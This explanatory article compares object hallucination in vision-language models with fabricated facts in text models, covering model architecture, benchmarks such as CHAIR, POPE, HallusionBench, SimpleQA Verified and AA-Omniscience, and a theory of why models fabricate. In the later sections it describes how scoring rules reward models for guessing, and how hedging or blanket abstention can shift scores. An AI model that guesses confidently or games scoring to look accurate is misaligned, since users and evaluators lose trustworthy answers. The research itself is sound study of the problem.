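# Invented objects and invented facts: hallucination in vision-language models and in text models compared

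## What are the two errors, and how does each kind of model produce an answer?

In research on language models, hallucination means fluent output that is false or that nothing in the model's input supports. A text model sometimes makes a false claim about the world. A vision-language model, a language model that also receives images, sometimes describes an object that is not in the picture. Researchers disagree about whether one word should cover these two errors, and the answer depends largely on how each one arises.

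A vision-language model can mention an object that is not in the image. In an example from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), a captioning system described a photograph of a plate of food as "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although there was no fork. The researchers also trained two helper models. One predicted objects from the image alone, and it listed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The other predicted each word from the preceding words alone, and its top candidate for the last word was "fork", so the invented object fitted the caption's wording better than it fitted the image.

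A text model can give a definite but wrong date when asked for an obscure person's birthday in a "closed-book" question, which it must answer without a search tool or document. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with Kalai's own birthday. The prompt asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. The three different answers suggest that the model held no stable record of the date, right or wrong.

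### From prompt to next word

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and at the last position computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these scores, called logits, as raw indications of how likely each next token is. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. If z(w) is the logit of token w, then

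P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

The probabilities add up to one, so the model always outputs a token. A model with no record of a birthday still produces a distribution over days and months, and "I don't know" appears only if those words score higher than the dates. The basic loop has no step that checks a word against the world or a picture before the model outputs it. Each output becomes input for the next step, so once "fork" is in the caption, the following sentence may well place it to the left of the plate.

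The main components inside the layers are attention heads, which copy information from some positions in the input to others, and feed-forward layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. Researchers think the feed-forward layers hold much of what a model has stored from training. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised example with the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head carries the information "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". A feed-forward layer there combines the two names into a representation of one person, and that representation triggers associations in the weights, such as "plays basketball". Another attention head moves the result to the end of the sentence, where it raises the logit of "basketball". The prompt didn't mention the sport, so the association came from the weights. Information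 stored in the weights is called parametric knowledge, as opposed to information in the prompt. Beckmann adds that the model stores only links it formed in training, and that these can be wrong.

"Feed-forward layers store facts" is a simplification, good enough for following an argument but too coarse for locating a particular fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, took prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and overwrote the model's internal states at chosen layers with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. They looked for an irreducible set of layers that still yielded "German". For most facts, the set contained several layers, often with gaps between them, and at least one alternative set also worked. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025)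 reports that in models built on Qwen, an open Chinese family, factual associations sit more in the early attention layers than in the feed-forward ones. Hochman and colleagues studied two open models of about 8 billion parameters, and the layout in the largest commercial systems may differ.

### How a picture gets into a language model

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format of the language model's token vectors. The language model then produces text in the way just described.

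The open model family Qwen3-VL is a typical example. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the encoder has 300 or 400 million parameters, while the language model has between 2 and 235 billion. The projector merges each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token. The encoder also sends features from its intermediate stages directly into the first three layers of the language model, which gives fine detail a second path into it. If an image of 448 by 448 pixels is cut into patches of 14 by 14, the result is 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 vectors before merging.

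After the projector, the image gets no special treatment. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), describing the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, notes that the patch vectors enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token". Attention heads can copy from them as they copy from words. When the kitchen caption reads "a plate, a knife and a", the logit of "fork" depends on both the image vectors and those six words. The words raise that logit, so to keep "fork" out of the caption, the image vectors have to lower it by more than the words raise it, or raise the logit of another continuation above it.

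The order of training matters here too. The language model in Qwen3-VL had already learned from text alone when the Qwen Team attached the encoder. They first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, with the encoder and language model frozen, and then trained all three together on about a trillion. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in their survey, *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, that the projector stage usually has the same objective as a text model, which is to predict the next token of the text. This objective rewards using the image vectors only to the extent that they make the text easier to predict, and after "a plate, a knife and a" the text is easy to predict without them.

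Some current models depart from this design by adding extra attention layers that give the language model access to the encoder's output, instead of placing image vectors among the words. Others, which researchers call native, are trained on images and text together from the beginning. Kimi K3's encoder is trained from scratch along with the language model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) borrows the design of Gemma 4 12B Unified, which has no separate encoder and uses a simple projection to turn pixel patches directly into tokens.

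*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these designs by training every model from scratch on the same data with the same total computing budget. An encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well as one trained beforehand. Models without an encoder did worse on questions about images, especially those that required reading text and charts, even when the researchers enlarged the language model by the encoder's parameter count. Having some parameters that only image tokens use did help, and those parameters could sit inside the language model's early layers. The largest language model in the study had 6.4 billion parameters, so the results can guide design but do not measure frontier systems. Most research on hallucination has used three-part models, and explanations based on faults in the encoder do not apply directly to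 models without one.

### What counts as each error

Object hallucination is a statement that an object is in an image when it is not, as with the kitchen fork. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses this narrow sense and does not cover the number, attributes or positions of objects. Perceptual hallucination is broader and includes any false claim about what an image shows, such as describing a steel knife as wooden or placing it on the wrong side of the plate. Omission is neither, because a caption that leaves out the knife is incomplete but contains no false claim.

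Surveys divide the wider class differently. Bai and colleagues sort errors into category, attribute and relation, and put miscounting under attribute. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, use object, attribute and scene levels, and put the number of objects at the object level. If a caption mentions two knives but the image shows one, that is an attribute error in the first scheme and an object error in the second. Readers therefore can't directly compare error rates by type between papers.

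Factual fabrication is a false claim about the world that a model produces from memory, with no source in the prompt. The wrong birthday is an example.

A language prior is the answer that training and the text alone make most probable, before the image has any effect. Rohrbach and colleagues describe over-reliance on it as memorising which words "go together". Parametric knowledge is what the model has stored in its weights, and the language prior is the answer this knowledge favours for a given piece of text. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) exposed the prior by replacing the picture with an uninformative one, such as random pixels, and asking a question that never named the pictured thing. They removed from their test any questions the model still answered correctly, because those answers had to come from the prior.

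### Agreement with a source and agreement with the world

An output can fail on faithfulness, which is agreement with the source supplied, such as a document or an image, or on factuality, which is agreement with the facts about the world.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a summary can be unfaithful to its source and still be factually correct. In one example, the source article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative selection for the London mayoral election. One system's summary included the words "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which misrepresented the article and was also false. Another system dated the election to 2016, which was correct but unfaithful because the article never gave the year. Over 90% of the material that the systems added from outside the article was wrong. That share may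 be quite different today, because the systems date from 2020 and contained far less factual knowledge than current models.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the two errors relative to a reference text, R. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains at least one claim that R does not support. It fails on factuality if at least one claim contradicts R, or is specific and untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from R therefore fails on faithfulness but passes on factuality. A summary that accurately repeats a mistake in its document is faithful but false. Anyone who measures hallucination has to choose between these criteria, and *HalluLens* (2025) defines faithfulness differently by treating the training data as a source to which an answer can be faithful.

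The gap between faithfulness and truth is narrower for photographs. A claim about what an undoctored photograph shows is also a claim about what was in front of the camera, so the invented fork is both unfaithful and false. The two criteria can still give different results when a caption goes beyond the picture, since "a kitchen in Lyon" could be true even if nothing in the image supports it.

### Two differences at once

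The fork and birthday examples differ in the kind of input, image or text, and in whether the input contains the answer. The photograph shows whether there is a fork, but the birthday question doesn't include the date. Combining these two factors gives four cases.

| | The answer is in the input | The answer must come from memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Text input** | A summary that contradicts its document | An obscure person's birthday, asked with no source |
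| **Image input** | A caption for the kitchen photograph | A question about who is pictured |

A question about who is pictured belongs on the right because a face doesn't show the person's name. The model has to identify the features in the image, then find the matching name in its weights. The boundary is not sharp. Chen and colleagues count it as a factuality error when a model mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids, but this could equally be described as misreading the picture.

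The usual comparison between hallucination in vision-language models and in text models sets the invented fork against the invented birthday. These errors differ in two factors, the presence of an image and the need for memory, so if they behave differently, the cause may be either factor or both. The split in the research literature adds to this confusion. Bai and colleagues observe that work on text models covers factuality and faithfulness, while work on vision-language models looks mainly at disagreement with the picture. A cleaner comparison changes only one factor, for instance by comparing the invented fork with the unfaithful summary.

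A few experiments do this for the right-hand column. Ashok and colleagues asked for the same fact twice, once naming the thing and once only showing it, and kept only cases where the model could identify the picture and knew the fact. Across seven models, average accuracy was 84.7% with the name and 42.05% with the picture. Accuracy also fell in arithmetic. When the models were asked to add to or multiply a handwritten digit that they could read, they were right 31% of the time, against 99% when the digit was typed. *VisualSimpleQA* (2025) similarly pairs each question about an image with a rewritten version that can be answered without the image.

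Most of the models that Ashok and colleagues tested were early designs with a largely separate encoder, and the penalty looks much smaller in later ones. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable test on 14 models, again excluding every case where the model misidentified the picture. Eleven did worse from images than from text. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small three-part model, fell from 30% with text to 19% with images, while GPT-4o, which the paper classes as native, fell from 77% to 73%. Two native Gemma 3 models did no worse from images.

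## How are invented objects and invented facts measured?

A researcher needs a record of what a picture shows to decide whether its caption contains an invented object, and a trustworthy reference answer to decide whether a model's answer is an invented fact. The tests for the two errors developed separately. They take their records from different places and differ in how they score a model that says nothing or expresses doubt. These choices can make the published error rate for the same model several times higher or lower.

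### Counting invented objects in captions

The oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It has an object-level and a sentence-level version:

CHAIRi = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions that mention at least one absent object / all captions

Suppose a model captions a kitchen photograph "a plate, a knife and a fork", but there is no fork. CHAIRi, the share of named objects that are absent from the image, is 1/3 for this caption. If the other nine captions in a set of ten name no absent objects, CHAIRs, the share of captions that name at least one, is 1/10. Neither version penalizes omissions, so the caption "a knife" would get a perfect score of zero.

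Earlier caption scores measured how closely a caption resembled ones that people had written, and they could miss an invented object. In one of Rohrbach and colleagues' examples, a system described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image had no bench. A second system wrote the same caption without the bench. The false caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard similarity measure, and the true one scored 0.54.

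CHAIR relies on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined objects of 80 kinds. Software makes the words of a caption singular and maps synonyms onto the 80 categories, so that "player" becomes "person". An object counts as present if annotators outlined it or if a human-written caption for the same image mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues used both sources because either one alone wrongly raised the hallucination rates. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "table", and people who write captions leave out much of what they see.

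The 80 categories also limit what CHAIR can detect. Plates are not among them, so the software would skip the plate in the kitchen caption and return 1/2 instead of 1/3. For the same reason, an invented napkin would not raise the score.

Caption length and the wording of the request also affect the score. If a model is wrong about 7% of the objects it names, and its errors are independent, a caption with two objects has a 14% chance of containing an error and a caption with ten has a 52% chance. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* compared two near-identical requests. When the researchers asked for "a short caption", LLaVA, an early open model, had a CHAIRi of 10.5% and MultiModal-GPT had 11.1%. When they asked for "a brief description", the figures rose to 18.8% and 18.2%, which reversed their ranking. InstructBLIP, whose captions averaged fewer than nine words,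 had the best score, under 3%.

### Asking about one object at a time

The same 2023 paper proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a test that uses yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", instead of captions. The usual version has six questions for each of 500 COCO photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent.

POPE chooses absent objects in three ways. Random sampling picks any category, out of 80, that annotators did not mark in the image. Popular sampling picks the absent objects that are most common across the collection. Adversarial sampling picks the absent objects that most often appear alongside those in the image, so a photograph of a knife and a dining table would probably lead to a question about a fork.

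How the absent objects are chosen makes a large difference. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, ran 17 open models on all three versions. One, a 26-billion-parameter variant of InternVL2.5, answered "yes" to 107 of the 1,500 questions about randomly chosen absent objects (7%). It answered "yes" to 506 of the adversarial questions about the same photographs (34%).

A bias towards "yes" can make a POPE score look respectable when it carries no information. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects to which the model says "yes"):

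F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Half the questions are about objects that are in the picture, so a model that always answers "yes", without using the picture, has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2/3. In the 2023 tests, LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1% of the adversarial questions and its F1 was 67.0%, about the same as if it had always answered "yes".

When asked about absent objects, LLaVA almost always said "yes", yet only about one in ten of the objects in its short captions was absent. It may therefore be agreeing with the question more than misperceiving the image. The paper checked POPE answers against captions only for InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which gave more balanced answers. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects to which it said "no", and MiniGPT-4's mentioned 5 of 1,445. This suggests that the two tests agree well for models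 without a strong bias toward one answer.

The bias also weakens the argument that POPE is less sensitive to prompt wording than CHAIR. The paper reports that LLaVA's F1 barely changed across four wordings of the question, with a standard deviation of 0.78 points, while its CHAIRi varied by 3.22 points across four wordings of the caption request. But all four F1 values were between 66.7% and 68.7%, close to what a model would score by always answering "yes", whatever the wording.

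### Separating language errors from visual ones

CHAIR and POPE detect a false claim without showing whether the model misread the picture or ignored it. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to tell these apart in *HallusionBench* by asking the same question under two conditions. Their test has 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images, 181 of which people edited to change the right answer. Some questions need a picture, such as whether two circles are the same size. Others, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, a model may be able to answer from its training, and the researchers also asked those without an image.

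A decision tree then assigns each failure to a cause. A definite but wrong answer with no image counts as "language hallucination". The same label applies when the model answers correctly with the original image, or with no image, and then repeats that answer when an edited image has made it false. Most other failures with an image count as "visual illusion", and the rest are mixed. In one example of language hallucination, the researchers swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map. GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, had correctly placed Delaware in the north without a map, and it gave the same answer when the altered map showed otherwise.

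By human grading, 22% of GPT-4V's failures were language hallucinations, 46% were visual illusions and 32% were mixed. For Qwen-VL, a smaller open model, under 1% were language hallucinations and 88% were visual illusions. GPT-4V answered every version of a question correctly 31% of the time, compared with 16% for random guessing.

The diagnosis is less certain than these percentages suggest because it infers the cause of an error from a repeated answer. A model that failed to notice the edit to the image would also repeat its answer, and the decision tree would misclassify this visual error as a language error. When a question comes without an image, a confident wrong answer about Texas is an invented fact, so HallusionBench puts some invented objects and some invented facts under the same label.

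### How well the image tests have aged

The HallusionBench results cover models from 2023 and early 2024. CHAIR and POPE are older but still in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) scores captions of up to 512 tokens with CHAIR, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE. As models improve, faults in the tests account for a larger share of the reported errors.

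Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine all 500 photographs in POPE and found errors in the labels. Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, the original annotators had labelled parsley as broccoli and a scooter as a motorcycle. Of the questions whose official answer was "no", only 1.7% were wrong, because someone had overlooked a barely visible object, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Another 4.3% were ambiguous because the answer depended on a definition, such as whether a teddy bear is a "bear".

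If parsley is wrongly labelled as broccoli, a model is marked correct for saying "yes" to broccoli, so the errors favoured models that lean towards "yes". After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous questions, the standard 26-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, which had said "yes" to 54% of questions, fell from first place to tenth by F1. The 78-billion-parameter version, which had said "yes" to 44%, rose from twelfth to second. On the random questions, the number of false "yes" answers nearly doubled for most models. However, the corrected labels don't make the test harder. Many of these models were already right more than 90% of the time on both present and absent objects, which leaves little room for POPE to distinguish between newer models.

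Other image collections have different gaps. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* adds 9,000 questions built from Pascal VOC, which covers only 20 categories. According to *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), most label errors in Pascal VOC are objects that nobody annotated, especially small ones. A model may therefore lose points for correctly reporting one of these objects.

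The other main fault is counting objects that a caption mentions without asserting that they are in the picture, as *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, October 2026) pointed out. For example, "a bench for people to sit on" does not imply that anyone is there. "A painting of a ship", "no cars are visible" and "possibly a remote control" are similar. The researchers collected 25,497 object mentions from the captions of five models, used GPT-4o to label which ones were assertions, and checked a sample by hand. CHAIR counted between 46% and 54% of the non-assertive mentions as hallucinations, depending on the model. THRONE, a later measure that asks a language model whether the caption implies that each object exists, did no better, at 48% to 55%.

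Counting non-assertive mentions, which don't claim that an object is present, hardly affects the results for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. Only 1.3% of its mentions are non-assertive, while 28.2% of the objects it asserts are invented. For the four newer models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters, 4.2% to 5.0% of mentions are non-assertive and 5.7% to 8.9% of asserted objects are invented. In 1,000 mentions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 50 would be non-assertive and 63 invented. At the rates that Hsu and colleagues measured, CHAIR would flag about 25 of the non-assertive mentions and 43 of the invented ones, so more than a third of those flags would be for non-assertive mentions. A developer could lower the CHAIR score by training the model to hedge less, without making it more accurate.

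Even the newer models' 5.7% to 8.9% may be too high. Hsu and colleagues counted an object as present only if COCO's annotations of individual objects included it, while CHAIR also accepts objects that human captions mention. CHAIR didn't flag 26% to 36% of the objects they labelled as invented by the newer models, compared with only 8% for LLaVA-1.5, so some of those objects were probably in the picture. This difference in labelling is too small to explain the whole fall from 28%, but the fall was measured in small open models and doesn't give a rate for the largest commercial systems.

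Results look much worse with a wider definition of error and harder questions. In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) marked individual false words in the answers of six small open models, including mistakes about number, colour and position. About 56% of answers about ordinary images contained at least one such word, although the answers averaged only about ten words. Two of the five question sets they drew on, HaloQuest and VHTest, were designed to test hallucination. The labelling was also difficult. The two commercial models that produced the first labels marked identical words in only 83% of answers, and people reviewed the disagreements.

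### Testing facts from memory

Tests of factual fabrication mostly ask for one short answer, which avoids having to decide what a longer text claims. OpenAI's SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has 4,326 questions of this kind. The paper notes that this format doesn't show whether a model that does well on short answers also does well on long ones.

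SimpleQA also had faults. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that 119 of its questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded, and that a third of all answers were dates. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, checked the answers against several sources and kept 1,000 questions. While checking sources, they dropped 145 of the 1,218 questions then remaining, about one in eight, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. Reference answers to factual questions can therefore be about as unreliable as labels on photographs.

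One question in SimpleQA Verified asks for the day, month and year of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim's birth (24 June 1896). The model being tested answers without a search tool; scores are nearly perfect when it has one. A second model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For numerical questions, any answer within a set range counts as correct. A reply that gives several possible answers without choosing one counts as not attempted.

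The final score is again called F1, but it combines different quantities from POPE's. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, it is the harmonic mean of C/N and C/A, which simplifies to

F1 = 2C / (N + A).

A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 30, has an F1 of 120/170, or about 71%. Because F1 penalizes wrong answers only mildly, guessing on the 30 would raise the score if more than about 35% of the guesses were right. An extra attempt raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of success exceeds half the current F1.

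In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and got 55.9% of those right, while Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% and got 54.1% of those right. The models were almost equally accurate when they answered, but Gemini's F1 was 55.6% and Claude's was 28.3%, mainly because Claude attempted fewer questions. Counting wrong answers is a better way to measure how often a model fabricates. Gemini gave about 44 wrong answers per 100 questions and Claude about 16.

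AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises fabrication more heavily. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used an automated agent to write difficult questions from authoritative sources in law, health, software and other fields. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. With c correct answers, p partly correct, i incorrect and a declined, the three measures are

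accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has an accuracy of 60% and a net score (right minus wrong) of 50. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, because the denominator includes only the questions it did not get right. The rate therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it lacks the answer, and can mislead readers who take it as the share of answers that are false. A model with 90 right, 10 wrong and none declined gives the same number of false answers, but its hallucination rate is 10/10, or 100%.

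Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, and Gemini 4 Carbon with the best net score. Entries marked "derived" in this table follow from the published ones and the formulas.

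| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | roughly 70% (derived) | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% (derived) | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 50% (derived) | 4% | 46 or lower (derived) |

Fable's net score of 46 means that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is roughly 70% of the 32% it did not get right. Argon's accuracy must be below 50%. At 50%, with 4% of the remainder wrong, its net score would be 48, and it would have been in the top three, where the lowest score was 46. So the model that fabricates least when it lacks an answer also gets far fewer questions right than the leader. The first version of the test showed the same pattern at lower accuracies. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 26%, and an accuracy of 16%, while GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of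 39%.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer. One that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and its net score of zero would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in 2025. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and note that no real model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

### What the two kinds of test treat as truth

CHAIR and POPE check claims about a photograph against what its annotators recorded. The fact tests check answers against a published source. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, restricts its memory questions to answers that Wikipedia supports. Both references are proxies for the truth, but the two kinds of test treat extra information differently. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) told annotators to mark any factual claim they could not verify from the image as a hallucination,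 so "a kitchen in Lyon" is an error even if the kitchen is in Lyon. SimpleQA Verified's grader ignores additional details as long as they do not contradict the reference answer.

The image tests also need a more complete reference. To call a fork invented, a researcher must be sure that the list of objects would include any fork in the image, so every gap in the list can cause a true statement to be counted as a hallucination. A question about a person's birthday needs only one entry, because every other date is wrong. Longer text raises the same problem as captions, because a model that writes a page-long biography from memory will include true details that no single reference contains.

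Even tests of the same kind treat doubt differently. POPE offers no way to decline. HallusionBench accepts "uncertain" when there is no image and marks it wrong when there is one. CHAIR doesn't penalise a captioner for leaving out a doubtful object, but often does for writing "possibly a remote control". Mickus and colleagues regard expressing uncertainty as desirable, so they had annotators leave such hedges unmarked. Among the text tests, AA-Omniscience explicitly invites the model to decline, while SimpleQA Verified rewards declining only modestly.

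These rules alone can create a difference between the two errors or hide one. Suppose a model behaves identically on 100 questions about objects in pictures and 100 about facts, with 60 right, 10 wrong and 30 declined in each set. Its error rate depends on the rule:

| Rule | Existing test with a similar rule | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of answers given | CHAIRi, if leaving an object out counts as declining | 14% |
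| Wrong answers out of all questions not answered correctly | AA-Omniscience | 25% |
| Wrong or declined out of all questions | HallusionBench, when there is an image | 40% |

A researcher who scored the pictures by the first rule and the facts by the second would conclude that the model fabricates facts nearly twice as often as it invents objects. Scoring the pictures by the third rule instead would reverse that conclusion. Two models can also get the same score despite behaving differently. A captioner that names 100 objects, 25 of them absent from the picture, has a CHAIRi of 25%, the same score as the model that made 10 false statements in 70 answers.

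The tests also differ in who chooses the claims. A captioning model selects which objects to mention and can keep to the obvious ones. In a fact test, the examiner chooses the questions, and both AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified select ones that leading models find hard. The newer captioners' 6% to 9% is therefore not directly comparable with Fable's 70%, because the first comes from small models describing objects they selected themselves, and the second only from hard questions that a large model failed to answer correctly.

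## Why do text models fabricate facts?

Kalai and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a base model trained only on true statements would still produce some false ones. A base model has been through pretraining, where it learns to predict large amounts of text, but not post-training, the later stages that turn it into an assistant. In the same paper, they argue that post-training leaves the problem in place because most tests reward guessing. Neither argument depends on how a model works inside, so neither explains why a model gets a particular fact wrong. Evidence on that question comes from experiments on recall and on models' internal states.

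### Judging a statement and producing one

The proof compares producing a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem. A language model can do both, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement, and a high probability can be treated as judging the statement valid. The proof shows that a model that judges validity badly must also produce errors.

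Let V be the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible but false ones, and |V| and |E| the number of statements in each. The training text contains only statements from V. Half the items in the judging test come from the training text, and the other half are random picks from E. The model accepts an item if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. If err is the probability that the model produces an error, and err_iiv is the share of test items it misjudges, then

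err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up.

The inequality follows from the two ways the model can misjudge a statement. If it accepts a fraction f of all the errors, it produces one of them with a probability of at least f, because each has a probability above 1/|E|. If it also rejects valid statements that make up a fraction r of the training text, it must assign a total probability of at least r − δ to everything it rejects. At most |V|/|E| of that can fall on valid statements, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest falls on rejected errors. The error rate is therefore at least f + r − |V|/|E| − δ, where f + r is twice err_iiv because each kind of misjudgment affects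 only half of the test.

For questions, the ratio |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of false ones. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.5%. A model that has never seen the birthdays might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, right or wrong. Then err_iiv is 1/2 and δ is zero, and the inequality gives an error rate of at least 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

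A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the inequality permits this. If the training text always gives a date, such a model puts all its probability on a response that never occurs there, so δ is 1 and the lower bound disappears. Pretraining discourages this solution because its objective rewards a model for giving high probability to text that occurs in the training data. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is above zero, the model could improve its score by scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down. A well-trained base model should therefore have a small δ and a high error rate on facts it cannot distinguish from falsehoods. The proof makes no assumption about the model's architecture, and in principle the prompt could include an image.

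### Facts that appear once

A second theorem estimates how often a base model will fabricate. It covers arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern, so that knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help with a new one. The estimate depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

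err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is again the smallest number of false answers to any question. Suppose the data consist of a billion statements of birthdays, 20% of them the only mention of that person's birthday. If δ is zero, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 0.5%, or about 19%. With only a million statements, the third term grows to almost 12% and the bound falls below 8%. "The hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate" is therefore a good summary for very large datasets only.

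The theorem relies on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a sample concern people mentioned only once, then about a fifth of any further mentions will concern people who are not in the sample, and the model can only guess at those. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that models forget what they have seen once. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much higher.

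An earlier form of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include prompts or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this earlier framework has no independent notion of truth. In that framework, a fact is whatever the source of the training documents contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a correct one. Hallucination in this sense is a failure of faithfulness to the training data. The 2025 version starts from a set of valid statements and assumes that all the training text belongs to it. This brings it closer to factuality, but no real training set meets the assumption, because real training text contains falsehoods, which models can repeat.

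The title of the 2023 paper also makes a stronger claim than the later paper, in which Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise said "I don't know" would never fabricate anything.

Missing facts do not explain every false answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the prompt contains the word. They attribute this error to a poor model, meaning one that represents the task badly. Here, the model receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and counted one D.

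### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to teach it thoroughly, because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a random guess at a birthday therefore scores higher on average (1/365 of a point) than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

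Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, which doesn't match its formula.) A model that is 90% sure expects 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points and should answer. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should abstain, and at exactly 75% it makes no difference. Right-or-wrong grading is the case t = 0, in which answering always pays.

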